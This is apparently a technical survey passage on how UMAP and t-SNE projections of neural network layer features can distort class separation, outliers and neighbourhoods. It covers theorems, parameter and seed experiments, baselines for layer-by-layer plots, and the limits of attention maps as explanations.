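With the published push, r = 1 − μ, this gives ν = μ as intended. With r = 0.004, the weights 1, 0.41 and 0.17 from the example give target similarities of 0.996, 0.990 and 0.977. The third neighbour has a sixth of the nearest neighbour's weight, but both targets are close to 1. The pairs can rarely all reach their targets in two dimensions, so the actual similarities are lower. Still, the targets are close to a yes-or-no list of which images are neighbours, and Damrich and Hamprecht conclude that UMAP is optimised to reproduce this list. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) likewise states that the plot does not reproduce the weights.

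Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on data from cells of the worm *C. elegans*. They inverted all the nonzero weights, so that a cell's most distant neighbour had the strongest pull. If the weights mattered much, this should have ruined the plot, but it looked similar and perhaps slightly better. The result is what the formula predicts, though this is only one dataset. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review by 21 specialists (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues), also treats the choice of edge weights as having little importance.

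In another test they ran UMAP on 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat ring. The points were already two-dimensional, and UMAP started from their correct layout, but it still squeezed the band of the ring almost to a line. They then replaced the graph's weights with similarities computed by the formula UMAP uses for points in the plot, which made the original ring the best possible layout under the published loss. UMAP still changed the layout, and the published loss rose from about 225,000 to 332,000. So a thin strand or a very compact group in a UMAP plot may be much wider in the feature space.

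### The affinities and objective of t-SNE

t-SNE uses the squares of the distances and gives every other image some weight, however small. For image i, the share of image j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all images except i, so the shares add up to one. The user sets a number called the perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours, and the program chooses each σᵢ to match it. (More exactly, it makes the entropy of the shares equal to log₂ of the perplexity.) With only three other images, at distances 1, 2 and 3, a perplexity of 2 gives shares of about 0.727, 0.236 and 0.036.

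The program then adds the shares in the two directions and divides by 2n to get one affinity Pᵢⱼ per pair. In the plot, the affinity Qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), scaled so that all pairs together add up to one. t-SNE moves the dots to reduce

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

A pair with a large P and a small Q adds a lot to this sum, so placing close neighbours far apart in the plot increases it more than placing distant images close together.

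Both methods can be treated as systems of forces in which neighbours attract and all dots repel. De Bodt and colleagues name UMAP's stronger attraction as the main difference, and it makes the groups more compact. If a UMAP plot has cleaner gaps than a t-SNE plot of the same layer, the extra white space comes from the method.

### Adding a constant to every distance

Suppose every distance in the UMAP example grows by 10, so the three neighbours lie at 11, 12 and 13. The third neighbour was three times as far away as the first, and is now only 18% farther. But the image keeps the same nearest neighbours and its ρ rises to 11, so the differences d − ρ are still 0, 1 and 2, and the weights are still 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The added 10 cancels in this way for every image, so the graph is unchanged. With the same starting positions and random draws, the plot is unchanged too.

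For t-SNE the same holds for squared distances. Adding a constant C to all of them gives

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and leaves p(j|i) unchanged for any σ. The same σ therefore gives the chosen perplexity, and every P stays the same.

Features with such distances exist. We can construct them by adding one new coordinate per image, equal to √(C/2) for that image and 0 for every other image. Any two images then differ in exactly two of the new coordinates, so their squared distance grows by C/2 + C/2 = C.

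The effect on class separation can be large. Take two classes in which images of the same class are at distance 1 and images of different classes at distance 3, and add 100 to every squared distance:

| | Original features | After adding 100 to the squares |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a class | 1 | √101 ≈ 10.05 |
| Distance between classes | 3 | √109 ≈ 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 | (10.44 − 10.05)/10.44 ≈ 0.04 |
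| t-SNE plot | two groups | the same two groups |

The t-SNE plot is identical before and after the change. In the original features, images of the other class are three times as far away as images of the same class. After the change they are only 4% farther away, which gives a silhouette score of 0.04 and would normally count as almost no separation.

Adding a constant to the squared distances changes UMAP's weights a little, because it does not add a constant to the distances themselves. If the constant is 100, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 move to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, and their weights become about 1, 0.46 and 0.13. The exact weights matter little in practice, so UMAP plots should be nearly as insensitive to this shift as t-SNE plots.

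A network could produce nearly the same shift without anyone designing it. If each of a class token's 768 numbers contains independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.26, that variation adds about 100 to the squared distance between any two images, give or take about 5. In the example, squared distances between classes exceed those within a class by 8, so two images from different classes would often be closer together than two from the same class. But an image's nearest neighbours come from the low extreme of its distances, and by a rough calculation for 5,000 images in two equal classes, nearly all of the nearest 15 would still belong to its own class. Both methods should therefore still draw two groups.

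This insensitivity is also a main reason the methods work. In many high-dimensional datasets all distances are similar, so methods that try to reproduce them give poor plots. De Bodt and colleagues saw this on 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve distances, produced a fuzzy cloud, while UMAP and t-SNE showed groups with recognisable topics. Subtracting a large common distance makes it easier to see whether groups exist, but the plot no longer shows how strongly they separate.

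### Why plots of two layers share no scale

Distances in one plot have no fixed relation to distances in another. If the gap between cats and dogs is twice as wide in a plot of block 11 as in a plot of block 3 from the same network, this does not show that the network separates the classes more strongly at block 11. The unit of length in a t-SNE plot comes from the 1 in 1/(1 + distance²), and in a UMAP plot it comes from a, b and the packing setting. None of these depends on the units of the features, and multiplying all of a block's features by 50 would leave its UMAP graph and t-SNE affinities unchanged.

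The silhouette example shows that the separation in the features can fall while the plot stays the same. If block 3 had the features in the middle column of the table and block 11 had those in the right-hand column, their t-SNE plots would be identical, but the silhouette score would drop from 0.67 to 0.04. Something similar is plausible in a vision transformer, where a token has accumulated 22 corrections after block 11. Any part of those corrections that is specific to one image and unrelated to its class increases that image's distance from every other image, much as random variation does.

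Even within a single plot, the scale varies because σ differs from image to image. Two dots at the edge of the cat group may be as far apart in the plot as two dots in the dog group, yet the distances between them in the features may be very different.

If the colours in a UMAP or t-SNE plot are mixed at block 3 and separate at block 11, the images' nearest neighbours have probably changed, which would be a real change in the features. But if the colours form separate groups in both plots, the width of the gap can't show which block separates them more. PCA, by contrast, rotates the features and drops all but two coordinates, so its axes keep the units of the features, although the features of two blocks may differ in size.

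### Theorems about what a t-SNE plot can hide

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turned the shift property into general theorems. They prove that for any dataset divided into groups and any fraction ε, however small, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible final layouts at every perplexity. (A final layout is one in which the forces on every dot balance.) In an extreme case, they show that a plot of two equal groups, each collapsed to a single spot, is optimal for some dataset at every silhouette score between 0 and 1.

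They built such a weakly separated twin of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. The twin keeps all distances in the same rank order, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours. The theorem therefore shows that the plot can't reveal how much closer an image is to its own group than to another, not that t-SNE invents groups where the neighbours are mixed.

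An exact twin also needs many dimensions. If the same positive amount is added to every squared distance among n images, the images need n − 1 dimensions. For 5,000 images that is 4,999, far more than the 768 dimensions of a ViT-Base class token. The flattened tokens, with 151,296 dimensions, would have enough. For class tokens the theorem holds only approximately, as in the example with random variation. Bergam and colleagues tested an approximate case by reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, which is common practice. The plots were no longer identical, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

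They also proved a kind of converse, that nearly identical data can produce entirely different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce for n points at a given perplexity, and any positive tolerance, there are two datasets that can produce those plots, one each, and whose corresponding squared pairwise distances agree to within that tolerance.

The shift explains this as well. Suppose that one dataset groups photographs by animal and another groups the same photographs by whether they were taken indoors, with distances of 1 within groups and 3 between them. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance makes each one either 10,001 or 10,009, so the two datasets differ by at most 0.08% for any pair. But the plot of one dataset still separates cats from dogs, while the plot of the other separates indoor from outdoor scenes. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and produced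 very different plots by changing the squared distances by at most 1%.

People often use projections to look for outliers, images that lie far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how far away t-SNE can place an outlier. They measure its distance as the width of the widest empty band separating it from the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). In any final t-SNE layout, this number is at most 3.266 plus a term that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. An image could therefore lie a thousand diameters away in the feature space and still appear within about 3.3 diameters in the plot. In their experiments, the number seldom exceeded 0.2.

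The limit arises because an outlier's shares add up to one, as every other image's do, so its total affinity to the other images is at least 1/(2n) however remote it is. If the plot placed it very far away, its affinities in the plot would be much smaller than that, and the attraction would pull it back. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in.

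A single extra point can also hide groups that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to almost every point than the points are to one another, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of them and the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot. They prove that at perplexity 1, an extreme setting, adding one point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no groups. Their evidence for ordinary settings is experimental. They chose the point to disrupt the plot, so the result doesn't show how often natural images have this effect.

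All of these theorems concern t-SNE. For UMAP, Bergam and colleagues report only experiments:

| Effect | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly and weakly separated data give the same plot | Proved | Similar groups in one test on the blood cells, but in different positions |
| Nearly identical data give different plots | Proved | Seen with the same 200 near-equidistant points |
| Extreme outliers don't look extreme | Proved, with the bound of 3.266 | Seen in tests; outliers often end up inside groups |
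| Added points hide groups | Proved for perplexity 1, seen at usual settings | Weaker response to one point; several can change the groups' shapes considerably |

UMAP's formula gives even the most remote image an edge of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour, and this edge pulls the two together in the plot. This makes the result on outliers unsurprising, but it doesn't prove a bound on where an outlier's dot ends up.

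### Theorems in favour of the plots

Other theorems support t-SNE. According to Bergam and colleagues, Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if a dataset consists of sufficiently well-separated, roughly spherical clusters, t-SNE draws those clusters as separate groups. Arora, Hu and Kothari covered a broad family of clusters, including mixtures of well-separated log-concave distributions such as the bell curve. Both results apply to the layouts that the usual step-by-step optimisation produces.

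These results don't conflict with those of Bergam and colleagues. Strong clusters in the features guarantee groups in the plot, but such groups can also appear without strong clusters. The positive theorems apply only when the separation is large enough, so a flat, mixed plot doesn't prove that the features are mixed. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show under reasonable settings. Those datasets didn't meet the theorem's separation conditions. If the colours overlap at block 3, the classes might be mixed in the features, or separated by too little for t-SNE to show.

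Colouring the points by class adds evidence that the theorems don't provide. In the example of animals and indoor scenes, tiny differences in distance decided which groups appeared, and in real features such differences might be noise. Suppose, though, that 5,000 independent photographs fall into two groups, one 95% cats and the other 95% dogs. Because the layout is computed without the labels, noise unrelated to class could not have produced this match. The plot is therefore good evidence that neighbours in that layer tend to share a class, although they may be only slightly closer to each other than to photographs of the other class. This reasoning requires independent photographs, so it does not apply to repeated scans of the same shoe, for example.

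So the plots support "class information is present at block 11" much better than they support "block 11 separates the classes more strongly than block 9". The second claim compares how strongly the classes are separated at each block, and the rescaling has removed that information.

### How many dimensions the neighbours need

UMAP and t-SNE do not draw every image's neighbours correctly, but perhaps a better method could. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked how many dimensions any method would need to do so. They describe the data as a graph with an edge between any two images that are neighbours. A layout preserves the graph if, for some radius r, all neighbours are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover the whole graph by drawing a circle of radius r around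 each dot and noting which dots lie inside. A smaller α allows some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours.

Two dimensions may be too few when an image has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. Suppose one image, the hub, has 20 such neighbours. With α = 1, all 20 dots must lie within r of the hub and at least r from one another. The directions from the hub to any two of them must then be more than 60 degrees apart, so only five fit in the plane. The number of dots that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows logarithmically with the number of dots.

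Snoeck and colleagues proved that all but a vanishing fraction of the graphs on n points have this problem. The number of dimensions these graphs need grows in proportion to log n, even when α is small. This holds for any metric space, including curved ones, under a general definition of dimension. In ordinary flat space with α = 1, most graphs need far more dimensions, at least n/15 − 1/4, which is about 666 for 10,000 points.

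However, "most graphs" are much denser than UMAP's graph with k = 15. If every possible graph is equally likely, a typical one joins about half of all pairs, so each of 10,000 images would have about 5,000 neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied sparse graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. For most of these, the required dimension still grows, but more slowly, roughly like log n / log log n. In flat space, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough for these sparse graphs, so the steep requirement doesn't apply to them.

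The required dimension can grow with log n even when the images form clear clusters. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs in which images of the same group are neighbours with a high probability p and images of different groups with a lower probability q. If p = 1, all images in a group are neighbours, and for α no greater than 1 a layout can put each group on a single spot, so the dimension depends only on the number of groups. For any fixed p below 1, the graph also records which pairs within a group are not neighbours, and the required dimension grows with log n. A plot can therefore show correctly that a photograph belongs with the cats but show wrongly which cats it most resembles. As Snoeck and colleagues point out, the positive theorems about t-SNE concern group membership.

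It is unclear how much this matters for a real layer, partly because the proven bounds are small at realistic dataset sizes. For 10,000 images and α = 1, the explicit formula for general graphs gives a minimum dimension of about 1.9, and the formula for sparse graphs with 16 neighbours per image gives about 1.6. Both are below 2, so neither rules out a good two-dimensional plot. The bounds grow with log n as datasets get larger, but at this size they do not settle whether such a plot exists.

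Features are also far from random. Two neighbours of the same image in a layer's features are often neighbours of each other, which almost never happens in a random sparse graph, because two photographs that both closely resemble a third tend to resemble each other. Some graphs of real images may be easy to draw. COIL-20, one of the datasets McInnes and colleagues used to test UMAP, contains 72 photographs of each of 20 objects, taken as the object turned through a full circle. If each photograph's neighbours are the views just before and after it, every object forms a ring, which fits in the plane without loss. Snoeck and colleagues name data that lie on smooth surfaces of this kind as an open case.

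The definition is also strict, since a layout fails if even one pair of images falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A plot that gets 95% of the neighbours right and one that gets 20% right both count as failures, although the first would be far more useful for judging whether a layer groups images by class. Snoeck and colleagues do not establish what fraction of the neighbourhoods a two-dimensional plot can preserve.

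## Experiments that change the projection and keep the features fixed

The theorems show what UMAP and t-SNE can do to a dataset, but not how much a typical plot depends on the settings, the random seed or the choice of method. Researchers test this by projecting the same data several times and changing only one of these each time. Any difference between the plots must then come from the projection.

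### Number of neighbours and minimum distance

UMAP's two most commonly used settings are k, the number of neighbours, and the minimum distance, which controls how tightly the dots can pack together. Coenen and Pearce (2019), in *Understanding UMAP*, varied both on a 3D model of a woolly mammoth's skeleton with 50,000 points. Readers know what a mammoth looks like, so they can see what a plot gets wrong. With very few neighbours, UMAP lost almost all of the animal's overall shape. With more neighbours, it followed the shape better but showed less fine detail. A larger minimum distance spread the dots out and made clusters less distinct.

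UMAP uses the minimum distance only for the layout, so changing it has no effect on the graph. If the dots for block 11 form tight clusters at a minimum distance of 0 and a loose cloud at 0.5, both plots come from the same graph, and the difference between them doesn't reflect a difference in the features.

Changing k, the number of neighbours, changes the graph, and a suitable value depends on the number of images per class. If a researcher projects 5,000 images from ten equal classes with k = 15, each image has 499 others of its own class. With 1,000 equal classes it has only four, so at least 11 of its 15 neighbours must come from other classes, and the colours may mix in the plot even if the layer groups the classes perfectly.

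Whether two groups separate in a plot can also depend on whether it was made with UMAP or t-SNE. Coenen and Pearce placed a tight cluster inside a wide, sparse one. t-SNE separated the two, but UMAP could not, especially in high dimensions. They suspect that UMAP connects the two clusters in its graph, and the geometry supports this. In many dimensions, two random points of the wide cluster are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre, so most of the nearest neighbours of a point in the wide cluster belong to the tight one.

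An image classifier might produce this arrangement if all the photographs of one class had nearly the same feature, close to the average feature of the other photographs. UMAP would mix the colours, even though distance from that average would be enough to distinguish the class from the rest.

t-SNE's picture of nested groups depends on its perplexity. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, used two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions, one of them 50 times more compact. At perplexity 30, the compact group appeared inside the other, but far too large. At perplexity 50, the outer group became a ring, which a reader could mistake for a one-dimensional structure.

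### Perplexity and clusters in random data

Wattenberg and colleagues also ran t-SNE on 500 points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions, with no groups in it. The plot showed distinct clusters at perplexity 2 and evenly spread points at perplexity 30. The even spread is more accurate because the points in such a cloud are all about equally far apart. Coenen and Pearce report that UMAP plots can also show false clusters, especially when k is low.

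Some of these clusters reflect accidents of sampling. *Basic UMAP Parameters*, part of the documentation for the standard UMAP program, umap-learn, projects random points from a four-dimensional cube and attributes part of the visible structure to places where the points happened to clump. Those clumps exist in the sample, but a new sample would have them elsewhere. A researcher can check for this by splitting the images in half and projecting each half separately. A large group that reflects the layer should appear in both projections.

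Colouring the dots by class also exposes most false clusters, but a very small false cluster can be all one colour by chance. With two equally common classes, three unrelated dots have the same colour a quarter of the time.

The paper that introduced t-SNE gives 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity, but a value in that range can still be unsuitable because the best choice depends on the size of the dataset. Wattenberg and colleagues arranged three groups of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this arrangement well at perplexity 50, but at lower values the groups looked equidistant. When each group had 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried showed the arrangement well. So two figures that both use perplexity 50 are not directly comparable if one shows 500 images and the other 50,000.

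Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that a perplexity of about 1% of the sample size can help preserve structure at intermediate scales. For 50,000 images that would be a perplexity of 500, which is slow to compute. Coenen and Pearce needed more than 42 minutes to run t-SNE at perplexity 500 on the mammoth's 50,000 points, and 51 seconds to run UMAP with ten neighbours.

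Stopping t-SNE too early also changes the plot. Wattenberg and colleagues ran it on two simple clusters and stopped it after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, and the clusters looked like lines or even single points. By 5,000 steps the layout was stable. Different datasets need different numbers of steps, so a researcher who uses the same number for all 12 blocks of a network should check that every plot has settled.

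### Starting positions and random seeds

The dots can start at random positions or at positions computed from the data, for instance with PCA. This choice explained a difference that researchers had attributed to the methods themselves.

In 2019, Becht and colleagues argued in *Nature Biotechnology* that UMAP preserves the overall arrangement of the data better than t-SNE and varies less between runs. But the t-SNE programs they used started from random positions by default, while UMAP started from a layout computed from its graph. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) ran each method from both random and informative positions. Given the same kind of start, the two methods preserved the overall arrangement equally well, and both did poorly when the start was random. Kobak and Linderman concluded that the original experiments were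 a warning against random starts and showed no advantage of UMAP itself.

This result also suggests a different explanation for the mammoth plots. Coenen and Pearce found that UMAP's plots were very similar from run to run, while t-SNE's varied widely, and they attributed this to UMAP's greater emphasis on overall structure. If they used the default starting positions of the time, those could account for much of the difference.

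Repeated UMAP runs establish less if they all begin from the same computed layout. Ten runs with different random seeds may then produce similar plots mainly because they started in the same place. A stricter test also varies the starting layout.

A random start can split a group in two. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* compares UMAP plots of a blood cell dataset made with the usual start and with a random one, keeping every other setting the same. With the random start, the natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, formed separate groups on opposite sides of a large cluster of other cells. These groups shared many neighbours, so the gap between them was an artefact. A similar split in a plot of cat photographs might lead a reader to conclude that the network distinguishes two kinds of cat.

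Such splits are plausible because the dots between the two halves of a group push them apart, and the program's moves may become too small to bring the halves together.

Kobak and Berens argue that random starts are a greater problem than any structure an informative start might impose, because the arrangement of clusters in a standard t-SNE plot often depends strongly on the seed. They also found that t-SNE's loss was no worse after an informative start. However, they report that the overall structure of the start survives the optimisation, which matters when a researcher compares layers. If a researcher starts the plot of block 3 from the finished layout of block 12 to make neighbouring panels look alike, some of the class grouping from block 12 could remain in the plot of block 3. Computing each start from the block's own features is safer.

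### Tearing

A projection tears a continuous set of points when it splits the set into separate groups. Wattenberg and colleagues produced tearing by running t-SNE five times at perplexity 2 on a trefoil knot, a single closed loop tangled in three dimensions. Two runs drew the loop as a circle, and the other three broke it, each in a different way. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotations and reflections. *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* found that t-SNE and UMAP also tore the mammoth, separating connected parts of its skeleton into false clusters.

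In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) provide a possible case in the layers of a neural network. Their network, DeepRx, is a radio receiver that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy signal. It is not an image classifier, but it is built from convolutional residual blocks like those of a ResNet. They simulated 40,000 signals and drew the signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how clean a signal is, evenly from a continuous range.

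For each signal, they summarised a layer's output by estimating how the values in each channel were distributed. They then searched the summaries for groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering program that looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones and leaves stray points out. They did this once on the summaries directly and once after UMAP had reduced them to five dimensions. With the same HDBSCAN settings and a minimum cluster size of 5, they found these numbers of clusters:

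| Layer | Without UMAP | After UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| In block B1 | 8 | 1,014 |
| In block B3 | 2 | 1,121 |
| In the output block | 139 | 1,176 |

In the output block, some of the 139 clusters were at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise range. The 1,176 clusters had no clear physical interpretation. Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP tore the data but do not prove it.

The number of groups differs widely among the three layers without UMAP but is almost the same after it. Someone who saw only the counts after UMAP would conclude that the network divides its signals into about a thousand groups at every depth.

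However, the clusters found without UMAP are not a ground truth. Both counts for the output block fall as the minimum cluster size rises, reaching 15 without UMAP and 219 with it at a minimum size of 19, so neither is a count of natural groups. Clustering in many dimensions can also miss real groups, because the distances between points are all similar. The extra clusters might be real groups that UMAP made easier to find. They have no known physical meaning, which makes this less likely, but they could reflect a property that nobody checked.

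The unstable cluster counts are stronger evidence against UMAP. Tuononen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler summary, the mean of each channel. In the output block, after UMAP to five dimensions, raising the minimum cluster size from 9 to 11 reduced the number of clusters from 613 to 2. A minimum size of 17 gave 251 clusters, and 19 gave 2 again. Without UMAP, the count fell steadily from 107 to 42 over the same range.

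Two-dimensional UMAP plots of the same kind of data, taken from the layer in block B1, showed continuous strands ordered by signal-to-noise ratio rather than a thousand separate clusters. The number of strands depended on how the researchers had summarised the layer before projecting it. Channel means produced one strand, while the fuller summaries produced two that met where the signals were noisiest.

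The paper also clusters features from the image classifier ResNet-50, but it doesn't repeat the UMAP comparison for them. The receiver result shows what can happen in a layer of a trained network, but it doesn't show how often this happens with photographs. Image features probably form clearer groups than these signals, since the classes themselves are distinct. Tearing is a greater risk for properties that vary smoothly, such as brightness or viewing angle.

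Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, compared UMAP with PCA on genetic data from African Americans, Puerto Ricans and people from Britain, Spain and Nigeria. UMAP placed most African Americans and most Puerto Ricans in two distinct clusters. On the first PCA axis, both groups were spread out between the European and West African samples, without a clear gap. The PCA result alone does not rule out a gap, because a two-axis plot can miss one along a third axis. But many people in both groups have mixed ancestry in varying proportions, so one would expect a continuous spread.

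Irizarry also shows UMAP splitting 100 random points from a single three-dimensional cloud into groups. He then drew new points and ran UMAP again, which gave a different result, so the difference between the two plots does not come from UMAP alone.

### The dispute in single-cell biology

The largest argument about these plots is in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and draw one dot per cell. It is relevant to image classifiers only because the projection methods are the same.

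de Bodt and colleagues describe the two sides. Critics such as Chari and Pachter (2023) emphasise distortion, and some have called for researchers to give up the plots entirely. Defenders such as Lause and colleagues (2024) emphasise their practical usefulness.

Neighbour overlap is one way to measure distortion. It is the share of a point's nearest neighbours that are the same in the full data and in the plot. According to a summary on Bashir's personal website, Chari and Pachter found that this overlap was often below 0.3 in large single-cell datasets.

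With 15 neighbours, an overlap of 0.3 means that between four and five of a dot's 15 nearest dots are true neighbours. That is a poor result for anyone who wants to know which particular cells or photographs resemble each other most, but it is still a hundred times the overlap of about 0.003 expected from a random plot of 5,000 images.

A low neighbour overlap also doesn't show that the plot has misplaced the groups. Suppose there are ten classes of 500 images, and a plot puts each class in its own island but scatters the images at random within it. Each dot's 15 nearest dots then all share its class, so the plot gets a perfect score for class agreement, the share of nearby dots with the same label. But its neighbour overlap is only about 3%, even if every image's true neighbours all belong to its class.

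Each measure rewards something different:

- Neighbour overlap rewards a plot for keeping individual images next to the images they most resemble.
- Class agreement rewards it for keeping labelled groups together. A plot can score well even if it exaggerates the gaps between the groups.
- The correlation between distances in the plot and in the features rewards a faithful overall layout. PCA can do well on this measure even if the classes overlap on the page.

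The usual argument about layers concerns grouping by class, so class agreement is the relevant measure for it. But neighbour overlap is useful for checking whether the plots of different blocks are equally accurate. If the overlap were 0.2 at block 3 and 0.5 at block 11, the projection would have lost more of block 3's neighbours, and the colours might be more mixed at block 3 partly because its plot is less accurate.

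De Bodt and colleagues take a middle position, treating the plots as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means. They add that clustering attracts less criticism, although it also requires subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more, since it typically forces every point into a discrete group. One member of the group, Leland McInnes, is an inventor of UMAP, so not all of them are outsiders to the dispute. But their position fits the receiver results, in which the clustering program's settings changed the counts even without UMAP.

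### Baselines for a layer-by-layer plot

When the colours separate with depth across a row of plots, training may have taught the network to group the classes step by step, but several other things could also produce this pattern. A baseline can test for each of these alternatives.

The simplest baseline is a plot of the raw pixels. Irizarry made one with 5,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He kept only the pixels that varied most between images and turned each of them fully on or off. He measured the distance between two images as the share of their "on" pixels that only one of them had. UMAP with ten neighbours tended to show ten clusters that matched the ten digits, with some images in the wrong cluster. Because this plot involved no neural network, ten clean groups at block 1 of a digit classifier would be weak evidence of what the block had learned.

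Pixel baselines should look much worse for photographs, because two pictures of cats may have hardly any pixels in common. The baselines matter most for datasets with uniform framing, such as digits, medical scans or the repeated shoe scans that Niu and colleagues used.

The untrained network, which Rauber, Fadel and colleagues also plotted, is a closer comparison. A layer-by-layer figure needs a plot of it at every depth shown. Even with random weights, a convolutional network that repeatedly pools its grids makes slightly shifted pictures more alike, which could increase the grouping by class from block to block before the network has learned anything. The effect of training is the difference between the trained and untrained networks at the same block.

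Shuffling the class labels that colour a plot, without moving the points, shows how often neighbours would share a class by chance. If 90% of the images are cats and 10% are dogs, two random images belong to the same class 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Neighbours that share a class 85% of the time are barely better than chance, although the plot may look well sorted.

The researcher can also train a new network on shuffled labels. A large network may be able to memorise them, and the deep features of its training images could then form clean groups by label, although the labels have nothing to do with the pictures. A clean plot of training images may therefore show only that the network has fitted its training data. A plot of new images from the shuffled-label network should show mixed colours, so researchers should use images that the network did not see in training.

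Both the projection and the training use random seeds. Rerunning the projection with a different seed shows how much a plot depends on the layout process. Retraining the network with a different seed produces a new copy, which shows whether a pattern belongs to this kind of model or only to one copy. If the colours first separate at block 7 in one copy and at block 9 in another, a claim about block 7 applies only to the first copy.

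Every panel should also use the same images, k, minimum distance and type of feature. If an author tunes the settings of each panel until it looks clear, or uses more images for some blocks than for others, differences between the panels may come from those choices.

Checking trained and untrained versions of a 12-block network with five projection seeds and three values of k takes 12 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 360 plots. Few readers would look through that many, so an author can compute the class agreement for each plot and report the range for each network at every block. If the two networks' ranges overlap at block 4, the plots are little evidence that training has grouped the classes there.

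### Projections that use the labels

All these baselines assume that the projection doesn't use the labels, but supervised UMAP does. It builds the usual graph of neighbours, then weakens the edges between images with different labels before it draws the layout. The separation in the plot therefore comes partly from the labels the researcher supplied.

If a layer contains no class information and the images fall into ten equal classes, on average 1.5 of an image's 15 neighbours share its label by chance. If all edges start with equal weight and the program keeps only 1% of the weight of each edge between images with different labels, the 13.5 neighbours with other labels pull as strongly as 0.135 ordinary ones. About 92% of the total pull then comes from images with the same label, up from 10%. Groups of one colour can therefore appear in the plot even when the features contain no class information.

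Shuffling the labels reveals this problem if the researcher shuffles them before running supervised UMAP, not just before colouring the dots. If the shuffled labels also produce separate groups, the separation with the real labels is not evidence about the layer. Supervised UMAP can still be useful if the researcher fits it to one set of labelled images and then places new images using only their features. If the new images land among others of their class more often than expected by chance, the features contain class information, and the plot works much like a classifier tested on new data.

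A projection that uses the network's predictions instead of the true labels has a related flaw. The predictions come after the last block, so if they help place the dots for block 3, classes can separate in that plot because of what the network computed in blocks 4 to 12.

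## Tests of whether attention maps show what a layer uses

Attention maps are made without a layout algorithm, so they avoid the distortions of UMAP and t-SNE. But a bright area on the map doesn't prove that the network uses that part of the image. Researchers have tested this by measuring the vectors that the attention weights multiply, changing the weights, and removing image patches to see whether the class score falls.

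### Weight and contribution

A patch's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times its value vector, so the vector's length matters as much as the weight. A patch with weight 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, measured after the head's matrices have transformed it, adds a vector of length 0.06. A patch with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as long, although the patch looks only one-sixth as bright on the map.

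Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to, instead of measuring the weight alone. They applied this to BERT, a language model in which many heads put much of their attention on the marker that separates sentences. The marker's transformed vectors were short, so it contributed little to the heads' output.

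The product still leaves out the direction of each contribution. Two patches that each add a vector of length 0.2 can cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the "cat" score. The product also leaves out the residual connection. If the class token already has length 10 when it enters the block, a contribution of 0.2 changes it by at most 2%, and the map looks the same whether the block changes the token a lot or very little.

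In a deep block, a bright square on an attention map doesn't necessarily mean that the class token is using information from the pixels beneath it. By block 10, nine blocks have updated each token with information from other tokens. When the class token attends to a token that started as a patch of grass, it may be getting information about a cat elsewhere in the image.

Information can also travel between patches that never attend to each other. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision transformer in which patches exchange information only through a few extra tokens, so a patch needs two blocks to influence another patch. A map of patch-to-patch attention in this network would be blank. With 64 extra tokens, the network reached 82.18% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.30% for an ordinary ViT of the same size trained the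 same way.

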